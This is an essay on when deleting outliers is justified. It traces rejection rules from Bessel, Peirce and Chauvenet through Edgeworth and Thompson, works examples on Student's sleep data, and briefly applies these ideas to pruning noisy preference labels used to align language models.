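# When Deleting Outliers Is Justified: Lessons from Robust Statistics and Their Use in Pruning Alignment Data

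## What an outlier is and what deleting one changes

An outlier is an observation that does not fit the pattern most of the data follow. Anyone who measures the same thing many times will eventually get one, such as a star position or a chemical assay that lies far from the rest. Analysts have long disagreed about whether to leave such observations out. *Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) traces the dispute back to the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel, who wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the value he had fitted, and to the American Benjamin Peirce, who in 1852 published the first rejection rule with some basis in probability. Bessel wanted to keep arbitrary choices out of his results, while Peirce and his successors worried more about blunders.

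The dispute now extends to data used to train language models. Developers collect human judgements of the models' answers, know that some of the judgements are wrong, and often remove the suspect ones before training. Much of the statistical argument about outlying measurements applies here too, but an unusual judgement may be a sincere minority opinion rather than an error.

### Ten patients and one large value

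Statisticians have often argued about outliers over the same ten numbers. They come from a trial of sleeping drugs at the Michigan Asylum for the Insane at Kalamazoo, which the pharmacologists Arthur Cushny and Alvin Peebles published in 1905. Two young doctors there gave patients several drugs in alternation, left some nights without treatment for comparison, and noted the hours of sleep, according to the James Lind Library's *Cushny and Peebles and optical isomers*. Subtracting each patient's average sleep on one drug from the same patient's average on another gives these differences, in hours:

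1.2, 2.4, 1.3, 1.3, 0.0, 1.0, 1.8, 0.8, 4.6, 1.4

*The First t-Test* (Senn and Richardson, 1994) reprints these ten values from William Gosset's 1908 paper. Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery who wrote as "Student", used them to illustrate his new test for small samples. The values also come with the statistical software R, and according to R Documentation's *Cushny and Peebles Prolongation of Sleep Data*, numerous textbooks copied them as an example of a normally distributed sample.

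The mean, or average, is the sum of the values divided by their number, here 15.8 / 10 = 1.58 hours. The median is the middle value when the values are sorted, or the point halfway between the two middle values when their number is even. Here both middle values are 1.3, so the median is 1.3 hours. A residual is an observation minus the value fitted to it. If the analyst fits the mean to every patient, the ninth patient's residual is 4.6 − 1.58 = 3.02 hours. The standard deviation measures the usual size of these residuals. It is calculated by adding up their squares, dividing by one less than the number of observations and taking the square root, which gives 1.23 hours. Many textbook methods assume a normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve on which about 95 percent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.7 percent within three.

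The effect of a deletion on the mean is easy to work out. If one of n observations has the residual z, then

mean of the others = mean of all − z / (n − 1)

and for the ninth patient this comes to 1.58 − 3.02 / 9 = 1.24 hours. Other quantities change by very different amounts.

| | All ten patients | Without the 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (hours) | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| Median (hours) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation (hours) | 1.23 | 0.66 |
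| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.70 to 2.46 | 0.74 to 1.75 |

The median doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the values. If a slipped decimal point had turned 4.6 into 46, the median would still be 1.3, but the mean would be 5.72. Deleting the 4.6 reduces the standard deviation by almost half. Student's test, in its modern form, divides the mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. This ratio is 4.06 for all ten patients and 5.66 for nine. Including the patient who gained most therefore weakens the statistical evidence for any gain, because the 4.6 increases the spread proportionally more than it increases the mean. An analyst would want to keep the 4.6 to show a large effect but delete it to show a statistically secure one. The narrower interval is also justified only if the 4.6 was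 a mistake. If it was real, the remaining nine values underestimate how much people differ.

The data have other faults, none of which shows up as a stray value. Student mistook the two drugs for mirror-image forms of one substance, hyoscyamine, but the figures compare hyoscyamine with a different drug, hyoscine. The statistician Ronald Fisher repeated the mistake in an influential textbook until a New York biochemist wrote to him about it in 1934. Zabell (2008), in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*, points out the deeper problem that each patient's figure is an average over anywhere from three to six nights, so the ten differences do not share a single standard deviation for the formula to estimate. The data also leave out an eleventh patient, and generations of readers who studied the 4.6 did not know this. Cushny and Peebles had no untreated nights for this patient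 and so could not work out a gain over no treatment, but comparing the two drugs does not require untreated nights, and, as Senn and Richardson remark, Student could have included the patient.

### Why readings differ

In Anscombe's example of measuring the heights of people employed at a particular place, the readings vary for three reasons. The first is inherent variability, the real differences in height between people, which nobody can reduce without changing the population under study. The second is measurement error, which comes from using the instrument and also includes arithmetical slips between the notebook and the final table. If the observer reads to the nearest centimetre, no reading should be off by more than half a centimetre, though in practice some are. The third is execution error, which is any other gap between what the investigator intended to do and actually did, such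 as measuring a visitor who does not work there, recording something other than height, or picking a biased sample.

A reading of 205 centimetres could have any of these origins. It may come from a very tall employee, a 175-centimetre employee whose height a careless clerk recorded wrongly, or a tall visitor. Anscombe calls a reading "spurious" only if it has an abnormally large measurement or execution error, and concedes that an analyst can seldom check this directly.

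### Outliers, gross errors, genuine extremes and influential observations

Much confusion about deletion comes from treating these four as one thing.

Calling an observation an *outlier* describes where it lies without implying why. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an outlier as an observation an abnormal distance from the other values in a random sample, and leaves the analyst to decide what is abnormal. The Swiss statistician Frank Hampel, a founder of robust statistics (the study of methods that still work when the data or the assumptions are slightly wrong), describes outliers as data that do not fit the pattern of the majority. In *Robust statistics*, Hampel (2001) notes that they shade into ordinary observations with no clear boundary. Whether an observation is an outlier also depends on which pattern the analyst has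 in mind. The ninth sleep patient gained 4.6 hours on hyoscine, but two others gained 5.5 and 4.4. The ninth patient gained nothing on hyoscyamine, which was not unusual either, so only the difference between the two drugs stands out.

A *gross error* is an observation that is wrong because of a blunder, a faulty instrument or measurement of the wrong thing. Gross errors are often outliers, but not always. If a clerk had written 1.3 for a patient whose true difference was 2.3, the recorded value would fall in the middle of the sleep data, and no one could find the error by inspecting the values.

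A *genuine extreme value* is a correct measurement that lies far from the others. The 4.6 is probably one. In the original table, which Senn and Richardson reproduce, the ninth patient slept an average of 1.1 hours on untreated nights, 1.1 hours on hyoscyamine and 5.7 hours on hyoscine. A second preparation of hyoscine, which Student left out of his comparison, gave 5.8 hours. Each drug figure is an average over five or six nights. A single recording error could hardly have produced two such similar results, although the staff may have consistently misjudged this patient's sleep. Genuine extremes can be the most valuable observations in a dataset. Hampel gives the example of a survey point that suddenly seems to have moved, which could mean that the surveyor made a mistake or that the ground shifted.

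An *influential observation* is one whose removal changes the result noticeably. For the mean, more distant points have more influence, because the shift is proportional to the residual, as the formula above shows. This is not always true of other methods. Deleting the 4.6, for example, does not change the median. In a least-squares fit, a point far out along the horizontal axis can pull the line towards itself, which gives it a small residual despite its large influence.

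Large samples do not remove the problem. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a fast way to find the few observations whose removal would change a conclusion most. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, they found that removing just one changes the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. Extreme values can contribute to this sensitivity, but Broderick and colleagues prove that it can arise without any, even in a large sample and under an exactly correct model, whenever the effect is small compared with the noise. An influential observation is therefore a reason to doubt how widely a conclusion generalizes, but its influence alone is not evidence that the observation is wrong.

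Votes can be influential too. On the public site Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 votes for the most influential and found that removing two of them swapped first and second place. A vote can only be a win, a loss or a tie, so no vote can be an extreme value like 4.6 hours. But in both of these votes, one of the two leading models lost to a model ranked below fortieth, which is very unlikely under the fitted ranking. The votes may be careless clicks, or they may equally be the honest opinions of users who got a poor answer from a good model.

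### How common gross errors are

Hampel estimates that gross errors typically make up 1 to 10 percent of routine scientific data gathered without the utmost care, and can easily exceed 20 percent in some fields, including medicine. His 1973 survey in *Robust Estimation* gives some of the evidence: about 10 percent "wild shots" in engineering data, 8 to 12 percent errors in a spot check of medical records at a clinic, and 5 percent certain plus 2 percent suspected errors in different stations' seismogram readings. The industrial statistician Cuthbert Daniel reported one set of about 3,000 values in which he could find nothing wrong, but he considered it exceptional.

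These figures are old, and Hampel got several of them from remarks made at meetings or in other people's papers, so they give little more than an order of magnitude. Automatic recording does not eliminate errors, because equipment also fails. Even low error rates matter in practice. If errors occur independently at a rate of 5 percent, a set of ten observations has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance is still nearly 10 percent.

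### What an analyst can do with a suspect value

In the sleep data, the analyst can keep the 4.6 and report a mean of 1.58 hours. If the original record shows what the value should have been, the analyst can correct it. For example, if the asylum's notebook had shown 1.6, the mean would be 1.28. Deleting the value gives 1.24. A milder option is to give it less weight. At half weight, the 4.6 adds 2.3 to the sum and 0.5 to the count, so the mean is 13.5 / 9.5 = 1.42. Finally, the analyst can report the value separately, giving a mean of 1.24 for nine patients and stating next to it that a tenth patient gained 4.6.

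Deleting an outlier and setting it aside produce the same average, but readers can dispute the exclusion only if they know about it. Anscombe thought the real argument was about "how far the fact of a rejection can be forgotten", since even the sternest opponents of rejection make an exception for obviously incorrect readings. The choice depends largely on what caused the outlier. If the analyst could be sure that a large error had spoiled the value beyond repair, Anscombe would allow it to be discarded and forgotten. If the value instead reflected some peculiarity of the population, it might still make sense to leave it out of a least-squares calculation, but the report would have to mention it. Hampel also recommends setting outliers aside for separate treatment instead of routinely throwing them away.

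It also depends on the estimand, the quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. Anscombe notes that for the output of a farm or factory, one has to measure the mean yield, and a median will not do, however well it resists stray values. Incomes raise the same difficulty because a few people really do earn enormous sums, and Hampel accepts that robust methods do not apply when the aim is to average a quantity that itself varies so widely. Hampel also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that analysts always want the average of all the values in the file, "however wrong they be". In the sleep data, 1.3 hours is a fair answer to what a typical patient gained from one drug over the other. But if the 4.6 is real, the ten patients together gained 15.8 hours a night, and multiplying 1.3 or 1.24 by ten does not give that total.

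### Alignment data

Alignment data are the demonstrations, comparisons and ratings that developers use to train a language model to behave as they intend. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model towards answers that score well. Wrong labels can distort the scores and therefore the model's behaviour, which is the reason for pruning, the removal of selected examples before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) describe a preference data set as a mixture of good examples and a certain share of bad ones, much as Hampel and his colleagues describe measurements with gross errors. They compare 13 methods of cleaning such data. Some delete suspect examples. Others flip the labels to correct them, which assumes that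 whoever cleans the data knows better than the judge which answer was preferable.

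## Asking what caused the anomaly

Anyone who corrects or deletes a suspect value needs some idea of what went wrong with it. Eighteenth-century scientists often deleted values without knowing. In 1755 Christopher Maire and Roger Boscovich used five measured arcs of the meridian to estimate how much the earth is flattened at the poles. Each of the ten possible pairs of arcs gives a separate estimate. Boscovich got a flattening of 1/255 from all ten pairs and 1/195 after discarding the two most discrepant. He published both figures and was satisfied with neither, according to Harter's *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives* (1974). The modern value is about 1/298, so the deletion made the estimate worse.

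### The case against rejecting by size

In 1778 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to the way astronomers threw out observations that seemed too far from the truth and then gave all the others equal weight. This practice gives full weight to a reading just inside the astronomer's tolerance and none to one just outside it. Bernoulli would reject an observation only if some accident had made it questionable.

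He also proposed a way to combine sound observations that disagree. He drew the frequency of errors as a semicircle with a radius equal to the largest error the observer could make. His nephew Jean Bernoulli, in *Mean to take among observations*, summarized an unpublished version from 1769. The method first centres the semicircle on the ordinary mean and gives each observation a weight equal to the height of the curve at that point. The weighted mean becomes the new centre, and the calculation repeats until the centre stops changing. In one example the radius is 1,000 units and the observations are 0, 900 and 1,200, with a mean of 700. The observation at 0 gets a weight of 0.71, against 0.98 and 0.87 for the others. This moves the centre to 750, and further rounds move it to about 790.

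In the published version, Bernoulli kept the semicircle but looked for the centre that makes all the observations together most probable. For the same three numbers that centre is about 641, on the other side of the ordinary mean. An error close to the observer's limit is very improbable, so the estimate has to move towards the lone observation at 0. Bernoulli had found two plausible ways to use the same error curve, one of which gives a distant observation less influence and the other more.

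Other astronomers wanted no adjustment. Jean Baptiste Delambre, who reported on the French survey that established the metre, sided with those who never suppressed an observation, or gave it less weight, simply because it deviated from others of the same kind. Bessel's rule of 1838 also required every completed observation to contribute with equal weight, as Anscombe reports. The economist William Stanley Jevons shared Bessel's worry about arbitrary choices, warning in 1874 that arbitrary exclusion would let in bias and that the divergent number might be the true one.

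George Biddle Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made the most direct attack on rejection rules. In 1856 he studied Peirce's rule, which uses probability theory to set a limit on the residuals. He concluded that probability theory fails for errors of extreme size, and that the size of a residual can never justify rejection by itself. He would let an analyst reject a result only on the basis of the best available estimate of how large the errors could be.

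The normal curve never reaches zero, so it assigns some probability to every error, however absurd. Hermann Laurent illustrated this in 1875 by asking which astronomer makes an error of 361 degrees in measuring an angle. A rule based on the far ends of the curve therefore relies on the part that least resembles real measurement.

An analyst can still drop an observation because of how it was made. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss did so in 1811 when he calculated the orbit of the asteroid Pallas. He had twelve equations for six unknown corrections. He had little confidence in the observations behind the tenth equation, so he discarded it and used the other eleven.

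### The case for a limit

Adrien-Marie Legendre had given different advice when he published the method of least squares in 1805. The method chooses values for the unknowns that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, so a single residual of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1. Legendre recommended solving all the equations, then dropping any whose errors were too large to be admissible and solving the rest again. He left the analyst to judge what was admissible.

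Peirce replaced this judgement with a calculation, and his rule had defenders. According to the bibliography *Miscellaneous Investigations 1851-1865*, Joseph Winlock replied in detail to Airy's objections in the same volume of the *Astronomical Journal*. Charles Schott spoke well of the rule in 1878 after twenty years of experience with it.

There are good reasons to want a fixed limit. Anscombe points out that one sufficiently wrong reading can ruin an analysis, no matter how many good readings accompany it. A fixed limit also partly answers Bessel's complaint about arbitrariness, because it leaves the analyst no choice after seeing the data. And asking for a cause works best for someone who was there when the readings were taken. When the astronomical writer Wright recommended a fixed limit in 1884, he meant it for a person who does the calculations without having made the observations,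 and so can't remember whether the telescope shook.

Mansfield Merriman combined the two approaches in the same year. He thought disagreement with other measurements was not usually enough reason to reject an observation, unless it went considerably beyond the limits set by the formal rules. But he would reject an observation whose residual exceeded four or five probable errors if the notebook also gave a reason to doubt it. (Half of all errors exceed the probable error, so this threshold is about 2.7 or 3.4 standard deviations.) Treating a large residual as a reason to check the notebook seems sensible.

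### Doolittle's two kinds of error

M. H. Doolittle explained in 1884 why the size of an anomaly can be a reason either to keep an observation or to delete it. He distinguished instructive errors, which indicate errors in other observations, from uninstructive errors, such as recording mistakes or pointing the instrument at the wrong object.

Suppose three surveyors measure an angle and get 30.0, 30.2 and 31.0 degrees. If they are equally skilled and nobody has blundered, the third reading is evidence that the first two are too low, and the mean of 30.4 takes this into account. A third reading of 32.5 would be evidence of a larger error in the first two and would raise the mean to 30.9. But if the third surveyor sighted the wrong church tower, the reading contains no information about the angle. The further the wrong tower is from the right one, the more the reading distorts the mean.

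Doolittle concluded that the larger an error is, the more important it is to keep the observation if the error is instructive and to reject it if the error is uninstructive. The decision should therefore depend on how probable each kind of error is. He criticized Peirce's rule because it compares two probabilities that both come from instructive errors, and so leaves out the blunders it is supposed to catch.

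An anomaly's size still provides some evidence about its cause. Ordinary errors are rarely very large, whereas sighting the wrong tower can produce almost any discrepancy. But to conclude that an observation far from the rest is probably a blunder, an analyst has to assume something about how often blunders happen and how large they tend to be.

### Edgeworth's three hypotheses

The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *On Discordant Observations* (1887), made such assumptions explicit. He thought authorities would disagree much less once they recognized that different causes call for different treatments. He set out three hypotheses about where a discordant value comes from and illustrated each with numbers he generated from random digits, so that he knew the right answer. Ten random digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.1. The 45 represents the true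 value that an astronomer is trying to find.

Under the first hypothesis, even the smallest mistake is larger than any ordinary error. Edgeworth supposed that the only possible mistake was to add 100 to a total or subtract 100 from it, and gave this series:

45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136

Ten digits cannot add up to more than 90, so the 136 must be a mistake. The 23 also looks suspicious, and Edgeworth put the odds against such a deviation at about 100 to 1. But no mistake of the permitted kind could have produced it, so it has to be an ordinary error and the analyst should keep it. The mean of all seven numbers is 53.1, and without the 136 it is 39.3. Because the cause is specific, the analyst can also correct the 136 to 36, which gives a mean of 38.9. Dropping the 23 as well as the 136 would give 42.6, which happens by luck to be closer to 45.

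Airy's approach suits this hypothesis because the analyst knows how large ordinary errors can be. A limit based on probability would usually lead to the same decisions, though it would also reject a total of 84, which is possible but extremely improbable. Edgeworth was not much troubled by this because the loss would be so rare.

Under the second hypothesis, mistakes can be large but may also fall within the range of ordinary errors, and the analyst doesn't know where that range ends. Somebody occasionally records the sum or the difference of two totals instead of a single total. Edgeworth's series is:

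50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38, 49

The 73 could be one high total or two low totals added together. The mean is 50.1 with it and 46.3 without it. Edgeworth put the odds against an ordinary deviation of this size at about 250 to 1, although an exact count of the digit combinations gives about 600 to 1 for a deviation this large in either direction. The probability that the 73 is a mistake also depends on how often mistakes happen and how often a mistake produces a 73.

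Edgeworth's example is simple enough to work this out. Ten random digits add up to exactly 73 about 3 times in 10,000. Two totals added together come to 73 about 13 times in 1,000. If half of the mistakes are sums and half are differences, a mistake produces a 73 about 6.5 times in 1,000, which is roughly 22 times as often as a correct total does. The result then depends on the error rate:

- If 1 percent of the records are mistakes, the probability that the 73 is a mistake is about 18 percent.
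- If 10 percent are mistakes, it is about 71 percent.
- The two explanations are equally likely at an error rate of about 4.4 percent.

Hampel estimated that gross errors make up 1 to 10 percent of routine scientific data, so an analyst who knows only that the data are routine can't say which explanation of an anomaly is more likely.

For this hypothesis Edgeworth favoured the astronomer E. J. Stone's rule, which rejects an observation when it is more likely to be a mistake than an ordinary error. The rule depends on how often mistakes occur. Stone admitted that nobody can determine this frequency precisely, but Edgeworth thought it legitimate to calculate with an undetermined value. The rule will sometimes discard good observations. Edgeworth thought this might be worthwhile, because large mistakes are too rare to cancel out in a short series, and an error's seriousness matters as well as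 its frequency.

Edgeworth also warned against judging the most extreme value as if it were the only one. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had noticed that the digit 7 appears unusually rarely in the first 608 digits of pi, with odds of about 45 to 1 against such a deviation arising by chance. But 7 was the most deviant of ten digits, and Edgeworth calculated that the odds against a deviation this large in the most deviant of ten are only about 5 to 1. The same caution applies to his own total of 73, which he found while drawing 280 totals. The chance that at least one of 280 correct totals lies that far from 45 is more than one in three.

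The third hypothesis involves no separate class of mistakes. All the observations measure the same thing, but some do so much less precisely than others. To imitate this, Edgeworth took averages of different numbers of random digits and multiplied them by ten:

31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5, 100

The second 43 comes from a hundred digits, while each 100 comes from a single digit. The mean of the series is 58.5, or 41.9 without the two 100s. Edgeworth preferred to keep all seven observations and give them different weights. An analyst in practice would not know how many digits lay behind each value, so Edgeworth used a method that infers the precision of the observations from their scatter. It produced two candidate estimates, 11 above and 11 below the mean. He chose the lower one, 47.5, because the product of its distances to the seven observations was smaller. If the analyst did know the number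 of digits behind each value and used it as the weight, the mean would be 43.7.

Deleting the two 100s works almost as well here as Edgeworth's weighting, leaving an error of 3.1 compared with 2.5. Edgeworth thought that removing huge errors by common sense might be "practically very good" under this hypothesis, even if it was not the most precise method in theory. Under the other two hypotheses, weighting can give too little weight to sound observations that lie far from the rest, such as the 23 in his first series.

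The third hypothesis also weakens the common argument that a value should be rejected because it probably comes from a less precise source than the others. Edgeworth asked why that should be a reason to reject it. Even if the analyst were certain of this, the best course would be to keep the value with a lower weight. If the only choice was to keep it at full weight or reject it, he considered the question very delicate, and the answer would depend largely on whether the analyst wanted to be right as often as possible or to avoid serious errors.

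### When the extreme value is real

Each of Edgeworth's series consists of measurements of a single true value, like repeated sightings of one star, but many data sets have no such value. An anonymous paper of 1821 had already distinguished repeated observations of one object, which differ only because of errors, from observations of a quantity that itself varies. When the quantity varies, an extreme value may be accurate.

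This distinction underlies Anscombe's view that an analyst may forget a reading that a blunder has spoiled beyond repair, but must report a real value even when leaving it out of a least-squares fit. He allows the analyst to forget the spoiled reading only if nobody wants to study such errors for their own sake. A laboratory checking its clerks' work, for example, would want to count every mistake.

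Deleting a gross error is also safe only if the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the correct reading would have been. Anscombe assumes this in his calculations but warns that it may not hold in practice. Suppose a clerk measures employees with a rod that ends at 190 centimetres and writes 0 for anyone taller. Every 0 is obviously a gross error, but deleting the zeros would remove the tallest employees and make the mean height too low. The analyst should measure these people again or, if that is impossible, report how many there were and that all were taller than 190 centimetres.

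Even when the analyst is certain of the cause, the right way to treat an outlier depends on what the analyst is estimating, as Hampel's example of incomes shows. Suppose nine households in a village each earn 40,000 a year and the tenth earns 640,000. The mean is 100,000 and the median is 40,000. A village council that wants to know how much a 1 percent income tax would raise needs the mean, which gives the correct total of 10,000. Applying the average of the other nine households to all ten would predict only 4,000. A shopkeeper who wants to know what a typical household earns would do better with the median.

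The cause still matters here. If 640,000 was a slip for 64,000, the mean is 42,400 and the tax would raise only 4,240, so the council has to check the figure before deciding to keep it. If the ten households were a sample from a large town, one genuine income of 640,000 would make the estimated mean very uncertain. Deleting it would make the estimate look more precise, but anyone who routinely deleted such incomes would underestimate the mean.

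The table below gives the suitable treatment for each combination of cause and estimand. In every case, the analyst should first check the record or repeat the measurement, if still possible.

| Probable cause of the outlier | Estimand | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A slip with a recoverable correct value, such as 136 for 36 | Any | Correct the value |
| A blunder beyond repair, unrelated to the correct value | Any | Delete it; Anscombe would not require a report |
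| A blunder that affects mainly high or mainly low values | Mean or total of a population | Do not simply delete; report how many values are missing and in which direction this biases the result |
| Measurement of someone or something outside the population | Any property of the population | Delete it |
| A less precise measurement of the same quantity | A single true value | Keep it with a lower weight |
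| Unclear: a blunder or an ordinary error | A single true value | Estimate how common blunders are; delete if a blunder is more likely, and give the result with and without the value |
| Real variation in the population | A typical value, or a line fitted to most of the data | Use the median, or leave the value out of the fit and report it |
| Real variation in the population | Mean or total of the population | Keep it |

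## Setting a limit for rejection

Analysts often can't find out what caused an outlier. If they still want the option of deleting it, they need a limit beyond which they will reject a value. Most of the classical rules divide the suspect value's residual by the standard deviation and compare the result with a limit. The ninth sleep patient's residual is 3.02 hours and the standard deviation is 1.23 hours, so the value of 4.6 hours lies 2.46 standard deviations from the mean. Some rules would reject it and others would keep it, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how often mistakes happen.

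### Peirce's comparison of two explanations

Peirce's rule of 1852 compares two explanations of the same data. Either all the observations are sound and the suspect ones have unusually large errors, or the suspect ones are abnormal and only the rest follow the normal curve. Under the principle quoted in *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003), the analyst rejects the suspect observations if the errors are less probable with them than without them, after multiplying the second probability by the probability of "making so many, and no more, abnormal observations". Without this factor, the comparison would nearly always favour deletion, because the remaining observations fit more closely once a large residual is removed.

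For one suspect among n observations, lying x standard deviations from the mean, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take 1/n as the chance that any given observation is abnormal. The chance that the suspect is abnormal and the others are not is then (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). For ten observations this is 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.039.
2. Calculate r^(n−1) × e^((x² − 1)/2) × P(x), which is the probability of the errors with the suspect kept, relative to their probability with it removed. P(x) is the chance that a normal error exceeds x standard deviations in either direction. The ratio r compares the standard deviation without the suspect to the one with it, and Peirce's approximation is r² = (n − 1 − x²)/(n − 2).
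3. Reject the suspect if the second number is smaller than the first.

For the 4.6, the second number is 0.002, far below 0.039, so Peirce's rule rejects the 4.6. The two numbers are equal when x is 1.878, the limit Ross's table gives for ten observations.

The limit depends on how many values the analyst proposes to reject. If it rejects a different number, the analyst repeats the calculation with that number, as Weisstein explains in *Peirce's Criterion*. For two suspect values among ten, the limit drops to 1.570 standard deviations, still using the original mean and standard deviation. The next most distant sleep value, 0.0, is only 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so the analyst keeps it.

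Edgeworth could not follow how Peirce arrived at a definite chance of a mistake. The figure is odd because it comes from the number of suspected readings, so an analyst who suspects one reading in ten automatically assumes a 10 percent error rate. The early calculations were also unreliable. Benjamin Gould published fuller tables in 1855 and rejected only one observation in an example where Peirce had rejected two. According to Harter, a later review found neither result trustworthy, because Gould had used Peirce's incorrect value for the standard deviation.

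### Chauvenet's half an observation

The American astronomer William Chauvenet reproduced Peirce's argument in 1863 and added a simpler rule for readers who might find the original obscure. The analyst works out how many observations at least as extreme as the suspect a sound sample of this size should contain, and rejects the suspect if the answer is less than one half:

n × P(x) < 0.5

A normal error exceeds 2.46 standard deviations with probability 0.014, so ten observations should contain 0.14 such values on average. Chauvenet's rule rejects the value 4.6 because this expected count is below 0.5. The limit for ten observations is 1.96 standard deviations, or 2.41 hours, from the mean.

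Some analysts then apply the rule again to the remaining data. The other nine patients have a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.66, which puts the patient with no gain 1.89 standard deviations below the mean. The expected number of values that extreme among nine observations is 0.53, so the rule narrowly keeps this patient in the data.

Chauvenet's limit rises with the sample size, as it should. In *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection*, Maples, Reichart and colleagues (2018) point out that an astronomer should expect some of about 100 measurements to lie beyond two standard deviations but none beyond four, whereas some of 10,000 will lie beyond three. Chauvenet's limit is 2.81 standard deviations for 100 measurements and 4.06 for 10,000. The rule is still widely used. Ross lists government laboratories, the aircraft makers Boeing and Sikorsky, and many university courses among its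 users.

Ross prefers Peirce's rule, partly because Chauvenet's threshold of one half is arbitrary, and gives an example where the two rules disagree. Ten pressure readings have a mean of 98.6 kilopascals and a standard deviation of 5.02. The two lowest, 89.0 and 90.0, lie 1.91 and 1.71 standard deviations below the mean. Chauvenet's limit of 1.96 keeps both. Peirce's limit of 1.878 rejects the 89.0, and his limit of 1.570 for two suspect readings then rejects the 90.0. Removing both raises the mean to 100.9. Ross doesn't give the true pressure, so the example can't show which rule is right.

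Edgeworth argued that Chauvenet's use of one half amounts to assuming that a set of observations is as likely as not to contain a mistake, whatever its size. Mistakes would then be rarer per observation in large sets than in small ones, which is hard to believe when the same observer is using the same instrument.

The rule also rejects many good observations. If the standard deviation is known, a clean sample contains on average half an observation beyond the limit. Bol'shev and Ubaidullaeva (1974), in *The Chauvenet test in the classical theory of errors*, proved that for a suitably chosen limit of this kind, the number of values beyond it approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. With an average of one half, the chance of at least one such value is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, so Chauvenet's rule would delete something from about two in five large,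 clean samples.

Edgeworth's other complaint was that Chauvenet treats the mean and standard deviation as exact, although a small sample gives only rough estimates of both. In Chauvenet's own example of 15 observations, the limit was 1.22 and the suspect residual was 1.40. Edgeworth's allowance for the uncertain mean raised the limit to 1.30, and his allowance for the uncertain standard deviation raised it by the same amount again. He concluded that the observation should stay, although his rounded figures put the limit at about 1.38, just below the residual. He also noticed that it might be better to test whether the suspect belongs with the others by calculating the mean and standard deviation from the others alone, which would lower the limit.

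### Stone's chance of a mistake

Stone's rule of 1868 makes the assumption about mistakes explicit. If a given observer makes one mistake in m observations of a certain kind, the analyst rejects a suspect when

P(x) < 1/m

For the 4.6, P(x) is 0.014, or about 1 in 71, so Stone's rule rejects the value if the staff at Kalamazoo made mistakes more often than once in 71 records. Setting m to twice the number of observations gives Chauvenet's rule.

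Edgeworth's warning about judging the most extreme value applies here too. He thought Stone should have used the chance that the largest of the ten errors would be this extreme. That chance is 13 percent, so the rule would reject the 4.6 only if the mistake rate exceeded 13 percent. Edgeworth admitted that the point was delicate. Ten observations also provide ten opportunities for a mistake, and allowing for this as well cancels out the first adjustment.

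In 1873 the English mathematician J. W. L. Glaisher objected to all rules of this type, arguing that it is inconsistent to assume the arithmetic mean is valid and then reject observations. People usually justified the mean by assuming that all the errors follow one normal curve, in which case every observation deserves equal weight, however far out it lies. Glaisher also argued that Stone's rule was impractical because nobody can determine how often an observer makes mistakes.

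Stone replied that the normal curve follows from treating direct measurements as equally valuable, and that even fairly large changes in m have little effect on the rule. The exchange continued into 1874 and, in Harter's judgement, was more heated than informative. Glaisher's charge of inconsistency seems stronger against Chauvenet, whose formula contains only normal errors, than against Stone, who allows for a separate source of mistakes. Stone was right that the limit changes slowly with m. It is 2.33 standard deviations for one mistake in 50 observations, 2.58 for one in 100 and 2.81 for one in 200. But the 4.6 is at 2.46 standard deviations, so the rule rejects it if one observation in 50 is a mistake and keeps it if one in 100 is.

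### Wright's fixed multiple

In 1884 Wright set the limit at five probable errors, or 3.37 standard deviations, for samples of any size. His reason, which Anscombe quotes, was that if the errors are normal, the rule rejects only about one observation in a thousand, "and therefore little damage will be done in any case". Wright was considering how much harm the rule would do if none of the observations were mistakes, without trying to work out whether a particular one was.

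Wright's rule and the common three-sigma rule, which rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, both keep the 4.6. Their limits are 4.15 and 3.69 hours from the mean, respectively. But neither rule can reject any value from a sample of ten if the analyst calculates the standard deviation from the same ten values, so this result is no evidence in favour of the 4.6. An extreme value increases the standard deviation as well as its own residual, and the ratio of the residual to the standard deviation can never exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten observations. Even if a slipped decimal point had turned the 4.6 into 46, it would lie only 2.84 standard deviations from the mean. The three-sigma rule needs at least 11 observations before it can reject anything, and Wright's needs 14.

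### Thompson and Grubbs: estimating the standard deviation

In 1935 William Thompson found an exact way to allow for the estimated standard deviation. His method is equivalent to comparing the suspect with the other observations, much as Edgeworth had suggested:

t = (suspect − mean of the others) / (standard deviation of the others × √(1 + 1/(n − 1)))

For the 4.6, t is (4.6 − 1.24) / (0.66 × 1.054) = 4.83. If all ten observations come from one normal distribution, t follows Student's distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal curve but has longer tails to allow for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. With 8 degrees of freedom, a value at least as far from zero as 4.83 has a probability of 0.0013. Ten clean observations should therefore contain, on average, 0.013 values this extreme, about a tenth of the 0.14 that Chauvenet's method gives. Chauvenet's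 figure is too high because the 4.6 itself nearly doubles the standard deviation used to judge it.

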